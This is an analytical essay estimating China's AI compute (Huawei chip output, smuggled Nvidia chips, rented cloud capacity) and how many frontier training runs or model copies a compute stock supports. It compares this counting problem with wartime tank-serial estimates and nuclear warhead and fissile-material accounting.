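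The amount of the stockpile left in 2026 is much less certain than its original size. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the stacks used to build about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but at a packaging yield of 80%, making them would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

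That remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so modest changes to the assumptions change it a lot. In the next table, only Huawei's share of the stockpile varies.

| Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks | Stacks left at the start of 2026 | 910Cs they could support |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 million | 20,000 |
| 80% | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 100% | 5.4 million | 540,000 |

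### Huawei's output in 2026

In its 2026 report on Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year. This is several times what CXMT's HBM supply would allow, because Huawei found a way around the HBM limit for half of the chips. The new Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT already makes in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference that processes the user's input, which depends less on memory bandwidth than generating the answer does.

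| Chip | Memory source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Domestic non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, extended by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Domestic HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The H100e column adds up to 870,000, assuming that each 950 of either version counts as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.77. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, less than 4% of the compute it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this only weakly confirms the estimate, because Epoch AI's largest entry, the 750,000 950PRs, is itself a reported Huawei plan, and Huawei could miss both targets for the same reason.

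The smuggled memory is the most speculative part. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of sending HBM to China and treated anything above the usual level as smuggling. It converted that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumed 80% went to Huawei. This method would also count revenue from any other boom in the distributors' business as smuggling, and Epoch AI itself calls the result a scenario.

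Other estimates for 2026 are much lower than Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a range of 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. At 8 bits, a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, which makes the range 155,000–400,000 H100e. Some analysts instead use a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works on. Under that measure, the B300's fast 4-bit mode raises the ratio to about 3.4 and the range to 210,000–540,000 H100e.

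Data centers offer a check on output, though so far a loose one. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarized a report that found Huawei's Horinger site had only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger's 81,000 H100e equals about 105,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia, which holds an estimated 123,000 H100e of 910Cs that may belong to ByteDance. Together, the two sites have the computing power of about 265,000 910Cs, more than Commerce expected China to make in all of 2025.

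This does not refute the Commerce figure, because the sites may contain chips made in other years or with TSMC dies. According to Epoch AI, only Horinger's first building was running at the end of 2025, with 19,000 H100e, and the rest started between May and August 2026. The chip counts also depend partly on Epoch AI's own production estimates. If SemiAnalysis is right, Huawei shipped over 700,000 H100e across 2024 and 2025. The two sites would hold less than a third of that, so Horinger's small size does not show that Huawei's output was small.

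### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure is based on two estimates of the flow, one from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and one from the chips that dealers sold in China.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed them on. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for.

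The 282,000 H100e is not a strict floor, although cases like these are often described as one because nobody detects all smuggling. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly says that $510 million of servers arrived, a fifth of the headline sum, although other passages suggest that at least half of the chips in the case did. Missing chips are even weaker evidence, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's went to China. A floor can include only chips shown to have arrived, which total far less than 282,000 H100e.

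To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI discounts the allegations and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected:

total smuggled = chips alleged × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

Its median detection rate is about 25% and its median total from this method is 530,000 H100e, which implies that it counts roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e as having arrived. A detection rate of 10% would raise the total to 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would lower it to about 165,000.

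No data on chip smuggling supports any particular detection rate. Epoch AI bases its median partly on research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33%. It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but two cases provide most of the evidence, so one more large indictment could change the estimate considerably.

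The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses 38–150 dealers, each selling about 200–12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives 117,000 chips. The expected total is higher because a few very large dealers can outsell all the others. Epoch AI also adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade.

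Online listings roughly indicate what dealers had in stock. CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers who gave quantities claimed an average of 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips. Even with an accurate stock figure, estimating annual sales would require knowing how quickly dealers sold their chips.

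The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging simulated draws from each. The combined median is 660,000, even though the lower estimate gets more weight, because averaging skewed distributions pushes the median up. If the two estimates were independent and lognormal, weighting them by their precision would give about 600,000 H100e, with an interval of 270,000 to 1.3 million. The choice of how to combine the estimates therefore matters less than the assumption that the evidence is independent, which is not entirely true because some of the same chips appear in both sets of cases.

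Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. A ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million). Epoch AI estimates only 23% more chips than he does but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The analyst started from the CNAS figures for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model also draws on CNAS, so the overlap between their ranges is not strong evidence that they are right.

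Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because reselling the chips is legal in China but sending them there breaks American export controls. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e, or 90,000–120,000 if Chinese customs recorded resale prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher.

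The gap may not all be smuggling, because the two countries may record goods in transit differently and ordinary servers fall under the same heading. The figure also covers only one route. Some of the servers may also appear in the criminal cases, so adding the figure to those cases could count some servers twice.

Tracing individual shipments finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments in six months of trade records. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value of the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

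### The total for China

Smuggling changes the estimated distribution of the world's compute but not its total, because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips. When Epoch AI added smuggling to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, its figure for China rose even though no new chips had been made. Errors in estimates for Huawei change the world total only slightly. Even SemiAnalysis's estimate of 556,000 H100e for 2025 is only about 5% of the compute sold worldwide that year.

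China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's smuggling report. This includes about 220,000 H100e of H20s, for which Chinese buyers paid nearly $18 billion. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives a total of roughly 1.9 million. Across the interval for smuggling, the total ranges from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, and the smuggled share from about 20% to 57%. The central total is close to a tenth of the world's compute, and Epoch AI's work on customs data also puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%.

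ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate, about 2.8 million H100e, because it also includes compute that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. A separate ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much compute China's AI companies would need for their models and reaches nearly the same figure. The writers worked independently and compared results only afterwards. But the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork, by its author's own account, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, so the two estimates could easily agree by chance.

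If the totals of 2.8 million and 1.9 million describe about the same date, the difference leaves roughly 900,000 H100e for rented compute. The supply would allow for that much, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 were commercially available to rent. That capacity serves customers from every country, so it is only a generous upper limit on China's share. Renting is generally legal, and the chips stay in another country's total. Rented chips belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers can use, but not in an estimate of what China could keep using if foreign providers cut it off.

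### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS study, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this to be legally imported H200s and 25% to be Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. His forecast was 670,000 B300-equivalents when measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing speed.

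The bandwidth figure helps show how many H100s he counted per B300. An H200 has 60% of a B300's memory bandwidth. If he counted a B300 as 2.5 H100s, switching to bandwidth would raise the H200s' total by a factor of 1.5 and the 910Cs' by 1.3, too little to raise the overall total from 320,000 to 670,000. A ratio of 3.4 or slightly more comes much closer. At 3.4, he expected China to acquire about 1.1 million H100e, including about 650,000 H200s. At 2.5, those figures would be 800,000 and 480,000.

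The H200 imports fell far short of this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported in May that Nvidia had American licenses and Chinese orders but had not shipped any H200s. The United States required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. In July an official statement still described exports as minimal. Sales then picked up, and AlphaSense lists $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter ending in October. At $22,000–30,000 each, that is 80,000–109,000 chips, or an eighth to a quarter of the number Grunewald's forecast implies.

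Grunewald's total could still be about right. He expected Chinese-made Ascends to provide 80,000 B300-equivalents, or about 270,000 H100e at the 3.4 ratio, but Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100e for Huawei. Adding roughly 95,000 H200s gives 975,000, close to his total of 1.1 million before counting any smuggled Nvidia chips. With the Institute for Progress's range for Huawei instead, the same sum is only 305,000–640,000 H100e, or 90,000–190,000 B300-equivalents. That would be near the bottom of his interval or below it, unless smuggling made up the difference.

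Grunewald's forecast also excludes chips that Chinese developers rent. Citing SemiAnalysis, he noted that one cluster Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026, nearly 80% of the total he expected China to acquire that year.

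## How many frontier-scale systems does a stock of compute amount to?

A "frontier-scale system" can be a model that a developer has already trained, a cluster that could train one, or a running copy of a model. These definitions give very different counts. A million H100-equivalents could train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 in three months, or run tens of millions of copies of a good open model at once. Neither figure measures how many frontier-scale models exist, because that depends on what developers have chosen to train.

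### Training runs from a million H100e

The number of training runs that a stock could complete in a given time is

N = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × time × share allocated ÷ operations per run

Utilization is the fraction of their peak rate that the chips achieve in practice, and the share allocated is the fraction of the chips used for these runs. At 16-bit precision, an H100 has a peak rate of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, half its 8-bit rate. A million H100e could therefore perform at most 7.7 × 10^27 operations in ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilization, which is typical for large training runs, they would perform 3.1 × 10^27.

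Epoch AI puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. With that figure rounded to 2 × 10^25, the million H100e could complete 154 GPT-4-scale runs if they did nothing else. Grok 4's training run, the largest Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the same chips could complete only 6.2 runs of that size. The Grok 4 figure is quite uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, it relies on vague public statements from xAI.

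In the next table, rows two to five each change one assumption from the first row, and the last two rows combine several changes.

| Assumptions for 90 days | GPT-4-scale runs | Grok-4-scale runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization, all chips | 154 | 6.2 |
| 8-bit precision | 308 | 12.3 |
| 20% utilization | 77 | 3.1 |
| A quarter of the chips | 38 | 1.5 |
| A tenth of the chips | 15 | 0.6 |
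| 8-bit, 50% utilization, all chips | 385 | 15.4 |
| 16-bit, 20% utilization, a tenth of the chips | 8 | 0.3 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 50, and using Grok 4 instead of GPT-4 as the yardstick changes every row by a factor of 25. If the number of chips were wrong by a factor of 1.25, the 154 runs would only change to 123 or 193. Anyone who quotes a number of possible runs should therefore state the run size and the other assumptions, which can matter far more than the chip estimate.

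The 8-bit row is optimistic because some steps of training usually stay at higher precision. Utilization also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates long answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating text leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time, so a model that needs a lot of reinforcement learning can take many more chip-days than an estimate based on its operation count.

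The assumption people most often forget is probably the share of compute that goes to final training runs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and serving customers, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs got less than a quarter of its compute that year. The share may differ at smaller developers. Epoch AI has estimated it for two Chinese ones, MiniMax and Z.ai, by comparing their compute spending with the cost of training the models they released about three months later.

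Epoch AI says that a developer with a million H100e could carry out "dozens" of GPT-4-scale runs simultaneously, which sounds like fewer than 154. The number depends on how long each run may take, and Epoch AI doesn't give a duration. If each run has to finish in 30 days instead of 90, it needs three times as many chips, and only 51 can run at once.

A monthly deadline would match the calculation in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, where Lee (2025) counted the parallel runs that one site could complete in a month at 16-bit precision. If the site was Amazon's New Carlisle, which held about half a million H100e at the time, his figure corresponds to at least 40 runs a month per million H100e. Using only a quarter of the chips for 90 days would also give dozens of runs, so "dozens" and 154 are compatible. Lee also expected Microsoft's Fairwater site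 in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI has since reduced and delayed its projection for that site.

### Compute divided among sites and owners

Dividing a national total by the size of a run assumes that the chips can all work together. In practice they are at many sites, and a run that fits the total may not fit any one site. If each run has to stay within one cluster, the number of runs that can proceed at once is

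runs at once = sum over clusters of (H100e in the cluster ÷ H100e needed per run), with each term rounded down

A GPT-4-scale training run needs about 6,500 H100e, and a Grok-4-scale run needs 162,000, if each is to finish in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. The table applies these figures to a stock of a million H100e.

| How the million H100e are divided | GPT-4-scale runs at once | Grok-4-scale runs at once |
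|---|---|---|
| One site | 153 | 6 |
| Four sites of 250,000 | 152 | 4 |
| Two sites of 300,000 and four of 100,000 | 152 | 2 |
| Ten sites of 100,000 | 150 | 0 |

Splitting the stock among ten sites hardly affects the number of GPT-4-scale runs, but it can eliminate Grok-4-scale runs if the deadline is short. Each site could complete a Grok-4-scale run in 146 days, so a country willing to wait five months could train ten such models. Splitting the stock therefore slows individual runs more than it reduces total training capacity.

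The Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab data centers in Inner Mongolia are a real example of this problem. They have 81,000 and 123,000 H100e, which together is enough for one Grok-4-scale training run in 90 days. On its own, Horinger would need about 180 days and Bayin Ulanqab about 119. Chinese developers couldn't necessarily train six such models at once, even though the higher estimates of the compute China acquired in 2026 are close to a million H100e.

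A developer can train one model at several sites by keeping a copy at each, training each copy on different data, and regularly combining what the copies have learned. If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, one exchange involves 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait for an exchange after every step, they are idle 44% of the time. Exchanging data only once every 50 steps would cut the waiting to under 2%, but the copies diverge in the meantime, which can make learning less efficient. Developers can also reduce waiting by overlapping the exchange with computation.

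Sites that can train together count as one cluster with somewhat lower utilization. The two sites in Inner Mongolia together have 204,000 H100e, so they could lose a fifth of their efficiency and still finish a Grok-4-scale run in 90 days. Their owners and users would also have to agree to cooperate, which may be a greater obstacle than the network. Rival companies seldom pool their chips, and each has customers to serve. The five leading developers together used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, but no developer could direct all of it to one model.

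Even at a single site, one training run may not be able to use all the compute. Google's Omaha site has an estimated 199,000 H100e, nominally enough for a Grok-4-scale run, but it contains several generations of TPUs. If a run has to use a single generation, only the chips of that generation count towards the compute available to it.

### Models that already exist

The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could in principle have completed about 2,500 GPT-4-scale runs in 90 days. Far fewer models of that size are known. In June 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

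The threshold for these 33 models is only about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, though people often call them GPT-4-scale. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of them and includes the other 8 because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the 25, 16 are at or above GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and two (Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4) are above 10^26. None reaches 5 × 10^26, since Grok 4 had not yet come out.

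Most of the figures are also uncertain. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its scores on standard tests, using the relationship between score and compute for models whose compute is known. Epoch AI checked this method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about 30% too low.

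A plain count treats a model just above the threshold as certainly over it and one just below as certainly under. It's better to add up the probabilities:

expected count = sum over models of the probability that the model's compute exceeds the threshold

Ten models that each have a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold add three to the expected count, even though none of them would appear in a list of probable cases. If the errors are lognormal, the probability for each model is

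p = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the error. An average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to a σ of about 1. The table applies this to the seven models on Epoch AI's list whose compute it inferred from test scores.

| Model | Estimated operations | Chance above 10^25 | Chance above 2.1 × 10^25 | Chance above 10^26 |
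|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% | 39% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 78% | 52% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% | 71% | 15% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% | 71% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91% | 72% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 97% | 87% | 33% |
| Expected count | | 5.8 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Plain count | | 7 | 5 | 0 |

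At the lowest threshold, the plain count is too high because it ignores the chance that some estimates are too large. At 10^26, it is too low because each of the seven models is probably below the threshold, but the expected number above it is about one. The probabilities would be more accurate if they took other evidence into account, such as Anthropic's statements about how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train.

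The sum can be right even if the errors are correlated, but correlation affects the range around it. Developers learn to get better performance from the same compute, so test scores can make all the newer models look larger than they are. Several models would then fall below the threshold together, and the true count could be well below 5.8.

Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it isn't confident enough to rule them out. Suppose the 33 have an average probability of 90% of exceeding the threshold and the 22 have an average of 20%. The expected count would be 34 (29.7 + 4.4), because the models wrongly counted would nearly offset those wrongly left out. These averages are guesses, but assigning a probability to each of the 55 models would give a better estimate than either 33 or 55.

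### Why the count is partial and out of date

Epoch AI was still publishing the figure of 33 in November 2026, and no reliable newer count appears to exist, though there must be more models by now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103–306 models by the end of 2028.

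Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It extrapolated the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year, then assumed that compute would be distributed among models roughly as in the past. These are forecasts from May 2025, so they can't replace a count of actual models.

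Counts of frontier-scale systems are hard to check because developers disclose little about their training runs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in September 2026 would have used around 3 × 10^27 operations, but the largest known run was for Grok 4, which was released 14 months earlier and used a sixth as much compute. Growth may have slowed, but at least part of the difference is probably due to large runs whose compute outsiders can't estimate.

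Even before that, compute figures were often missing. Of the 70 notable base models from 2023 that Epoch AI knew about, only 44 had an estimate of training compute. A developer may also finish a model months before announcing it, keep it for internal use, or abandon it. Public counts miss all of these models, even though training them took chips and time.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI's list of 33 models includes both GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the projection's rule would count them as one. A regulator who treats every substantially modified version as a new model could count many more models from the same training runs.

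### Copies running at once

Developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Epoch AI, but running one instance of a model takes only a few dozen. The cluster that trained a model could therefore run perhaps a thousand instances of it, and each instance can serve many users at once.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides the inputs for an example in which Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, runs on racks of 72 B200s. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and performs two operations per parameter, so a token takes 6.4 × 10^10 operations. A rack can perform at most 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second at 4-bit precision, enough for 11 million tokens per second.

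The real output is much lower. In Epoch AI's example, a user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer. The rack has to process all 9,000 tokens, which reduces the maximum to 1.25 million answer tokens per second. Relating each token to the earlier ones takes further computation, and hardware never reaches its peak speed. After calibrating its performance model against real measurements, Epoch AI estimates 400,000 answer tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second for each user, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable, one rack could serve about 11,400 users.

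The rack also needs enough memory. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which all the users share, and each user's conversation takes about 0.28 gigabytes. For 11,400 users, the total is 3.7 terabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes, so processing speed is the limit in this example.

A million H100e would be about 5,600 of these racks. The number of copies they could run depends on what counts as a copy.

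| What counts as a copy | Per rack | Per million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| One set of the model's parameters in each rack | 1 | 5,600 |
| As many sets of parameters as fit in memory | 26 | 140,000 |
| A user with a 128,000-token prompt | 300 | 1.7 million |
| A user with a 25,000-token prompt | 3,600 | 20 million |
| A user with an 8,000-token prompt | 11,400 | 63 million |

The figures for the two longer prompts come from Epoch AI's worldwide estimates, which also include racks of B300s. The arrangement in the second row isn't practical because it leaves almost no memory for conversations. With the same chips and the same model, the number of users differs 38-fold between the shortest and longest prompts. Epoch AI treats every prompt as new, so an agent that reuses what it has already processed would probably need less computation than the longest-prompt figure implies.

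The speed promised to each user matters nearly as much. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a rack reaches its maximum output with about 870 users, and adding more only slows each one down. If that output were 400,000 tokens per second, each of the 870 users would get about 460. An operator who promised each user 460 tokens per second could serve only a thirteenth as many people as one who promised 35.

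Frontier models may be larger than Kimi K2.6, in which case the same chips would run fewer copies of them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an October 2026 estimate that all the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million agents running frontier models at once, or billions running efficient open models. The number of agents a stock of chips supports can change within minutes, when an operator loads a different model.

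The number of copies isn't a number of workers either, because a copy may write faster than a person and still fail at most of a person's job. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers" by dividing the tokens its models process in a day by the number a human worker effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. That estimate applies only to tasks the models could already do.

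## How does a stock of compute differ from a stockpile of weapons?

Tanks are easier to count than AI systems because each tank is a separate object that nobody can merge with another or rent out by the hour. Even so, in August 1942 British and American intelligence agencies believed that Germany was making about 1,550 tanks a month, when the true figure was 342. Allied estimates became much more accurate once analysts began using serial numbers from captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes this history.

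### Counting tanks from serial numbers

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upward, and an army captures k of them at random. If the highest number among them is m, the best estimate of the total, which Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) derive in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, is

N = m + m/k − 1

If an army captures five tanks numbered 14, 37, 52, 81 and 95, it can estimate the total number of tanks as 95 + 95/5 − 1 = 113. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains the formula in terms of gaps. The 90 uncaptured numbers below 95 fall into five gaps, one before each captured number, with an average size of 18. The gap above 95 is probably about the same size, which gives 95 + 18 = 113.

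The typical error is about 1/√(k(k + 2)) of the total, where k is the number of tanks the army has captured. That is 17% for five captured tanks and 1% for a hundred, and the percentage hardly depends on how many tanks exist.

Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies used this reasoning to estimate production of the Panther, a German tank. They had only two Panthers to examine, but each had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and every tire was marked with its mold's number. On one tank, about 20 tires came from the same maker, and their highest mold number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or 80 molds. If the maker had owned 88, there would have been only a 7% chance that 20 random tires all came from the first 77, so 80 was unlikely to be far too low. Using the number of molds and British manufacturers' experience of how many tires a mold could produce, the analysts estimated that Germany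 was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. German records later showed that the number was 276.

Ruggles and Brodie compare estimates of total tank production with the same records:

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The first serial-number estimate was 39% too high, and the other two were 10% and 4% too low. The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8 times the actual figures.

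The actual calculation was more complicated than the formula because factories numbered their tanks in blocks of a hundred and often left the upper end of a block unused. Among the Mark II tanks in the sample, 42% of the numbers fell in the first quarter of their block and only 10% in the last. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped. Many of the numbers came from captured log books and repair records, which were hardly a random sample. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) calls the assumption of random sampling tenuous but notes that the estimates were good anyway.

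### Whether it would work on chips

If Nvidia numbered its H100s in one unbroken series, or in blocks that an outsider could work out, a random sample of 100 serial numbers would give the number ever made to within about 1%, far better than any estimate from revenue or packaging. German factories numbered their products in order to help trace defects and supply the right spare parts. A modern database can do both with random identifiers, so a chip designer could easily defeat the method.

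Random sampling would also be difficult. The newest chips go into locked data centers, while the ones an outsider can examine are mostly second-hand or confiscated. These are probably older than average, so an estimate based on their highest serial number would be too low.

The wartime analysts estimated from the numbers on components that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. It probably made no more than 6,000, because the factories ran short of sheet metal for the final assembly. An estimate of Huawei's chip output based on its dies would likewise be too high when memory is short.

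Estimates of assault guns were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943 because field teams neglected to record the guns' markings. The first count of V-2 rockets found 670 out of 1,900 because the experimental rockets were numbered in a separate series. A chip made for one country, such as Nvidia's H20, could easily have a separate series too.

### Warheads and kilograms

Nuclear warheads are distinct objects, like tanks, but nobody can capture a sample of them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. They base their estimates mainly on what they can learn about each country's missiles, aircraft and submarines, and on how much fissile material it has probably produced. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) that explodes in a nuclear weapon. It is measured in kilograms, so the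 warhead count is based partly on a continuous quantity, much as a count of AI systems is.

These estimates can be quite precise where other evidence is good. An American commander put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, and Kristensen and Korda think it was closer to 4,400. They know far less about North Korea. In *North Korean nuclear forces*, they estimated that the country had about 30 weapons in January 2023 but enough material for 50 to 70, depending on the design. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites more recent outside estimates of about 50 assembled warheads and material for up to 90. According to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, the South Korean defense analyst Lee Sang-kyu estimated 127 to 150 from the country's production rates and new facilities.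 The highest figure is three times the usual one, a wider disagreement than the one over Nvidia's sales, so counting separate objects is not always easier than measuring compute.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, converts kilograms of material into possible weapons using a unit called the significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the official definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses and are not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions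 about who might be building the weapon.

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that about 140 metric tons of plutonium and 1,100 tons of HEU were in weapons or available for them at the beginning of 2025. That is 17,500 significant quantities of plutonium and, if the HEU is 90% uranium-235, about 40,000 of HEU. The total is nearly five times the number of existing warheads, partly because many warheads contain both materials and countries keep material outside their warheads. Dividing a stock by the amount needed for one weapon gives a number of possible weapons, just as dividing a stock of compute by the size of a training run gives a number of possible runs.

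### Reconstructing past production

A country that gives up its nuclear weapons program has to declare how much fissile material it made, and it might hide some. Operating records can support the declaration, but a government can forge them. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, showed how inspectors could check the declaration against physical evidence instead.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some of the neutrons strike the permanent parts of the reactor and turn a few of their atoms into radioactive forms that last for centuries or longer. For small exposures,

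fraction of atoms converted = σ × Φ

where σ, the cross section, measures how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, and Φ, the fluence, is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter. For nickel-58, which is present in steel, σ is 4.6 × 10^−24 square centimeters. If inspectors find that 0.046% of it has become nickel-59, the fluence must have been about 10^20. They would take samples at several dozen points and use a computer model of the reactor to convert the fluence into plutonium.

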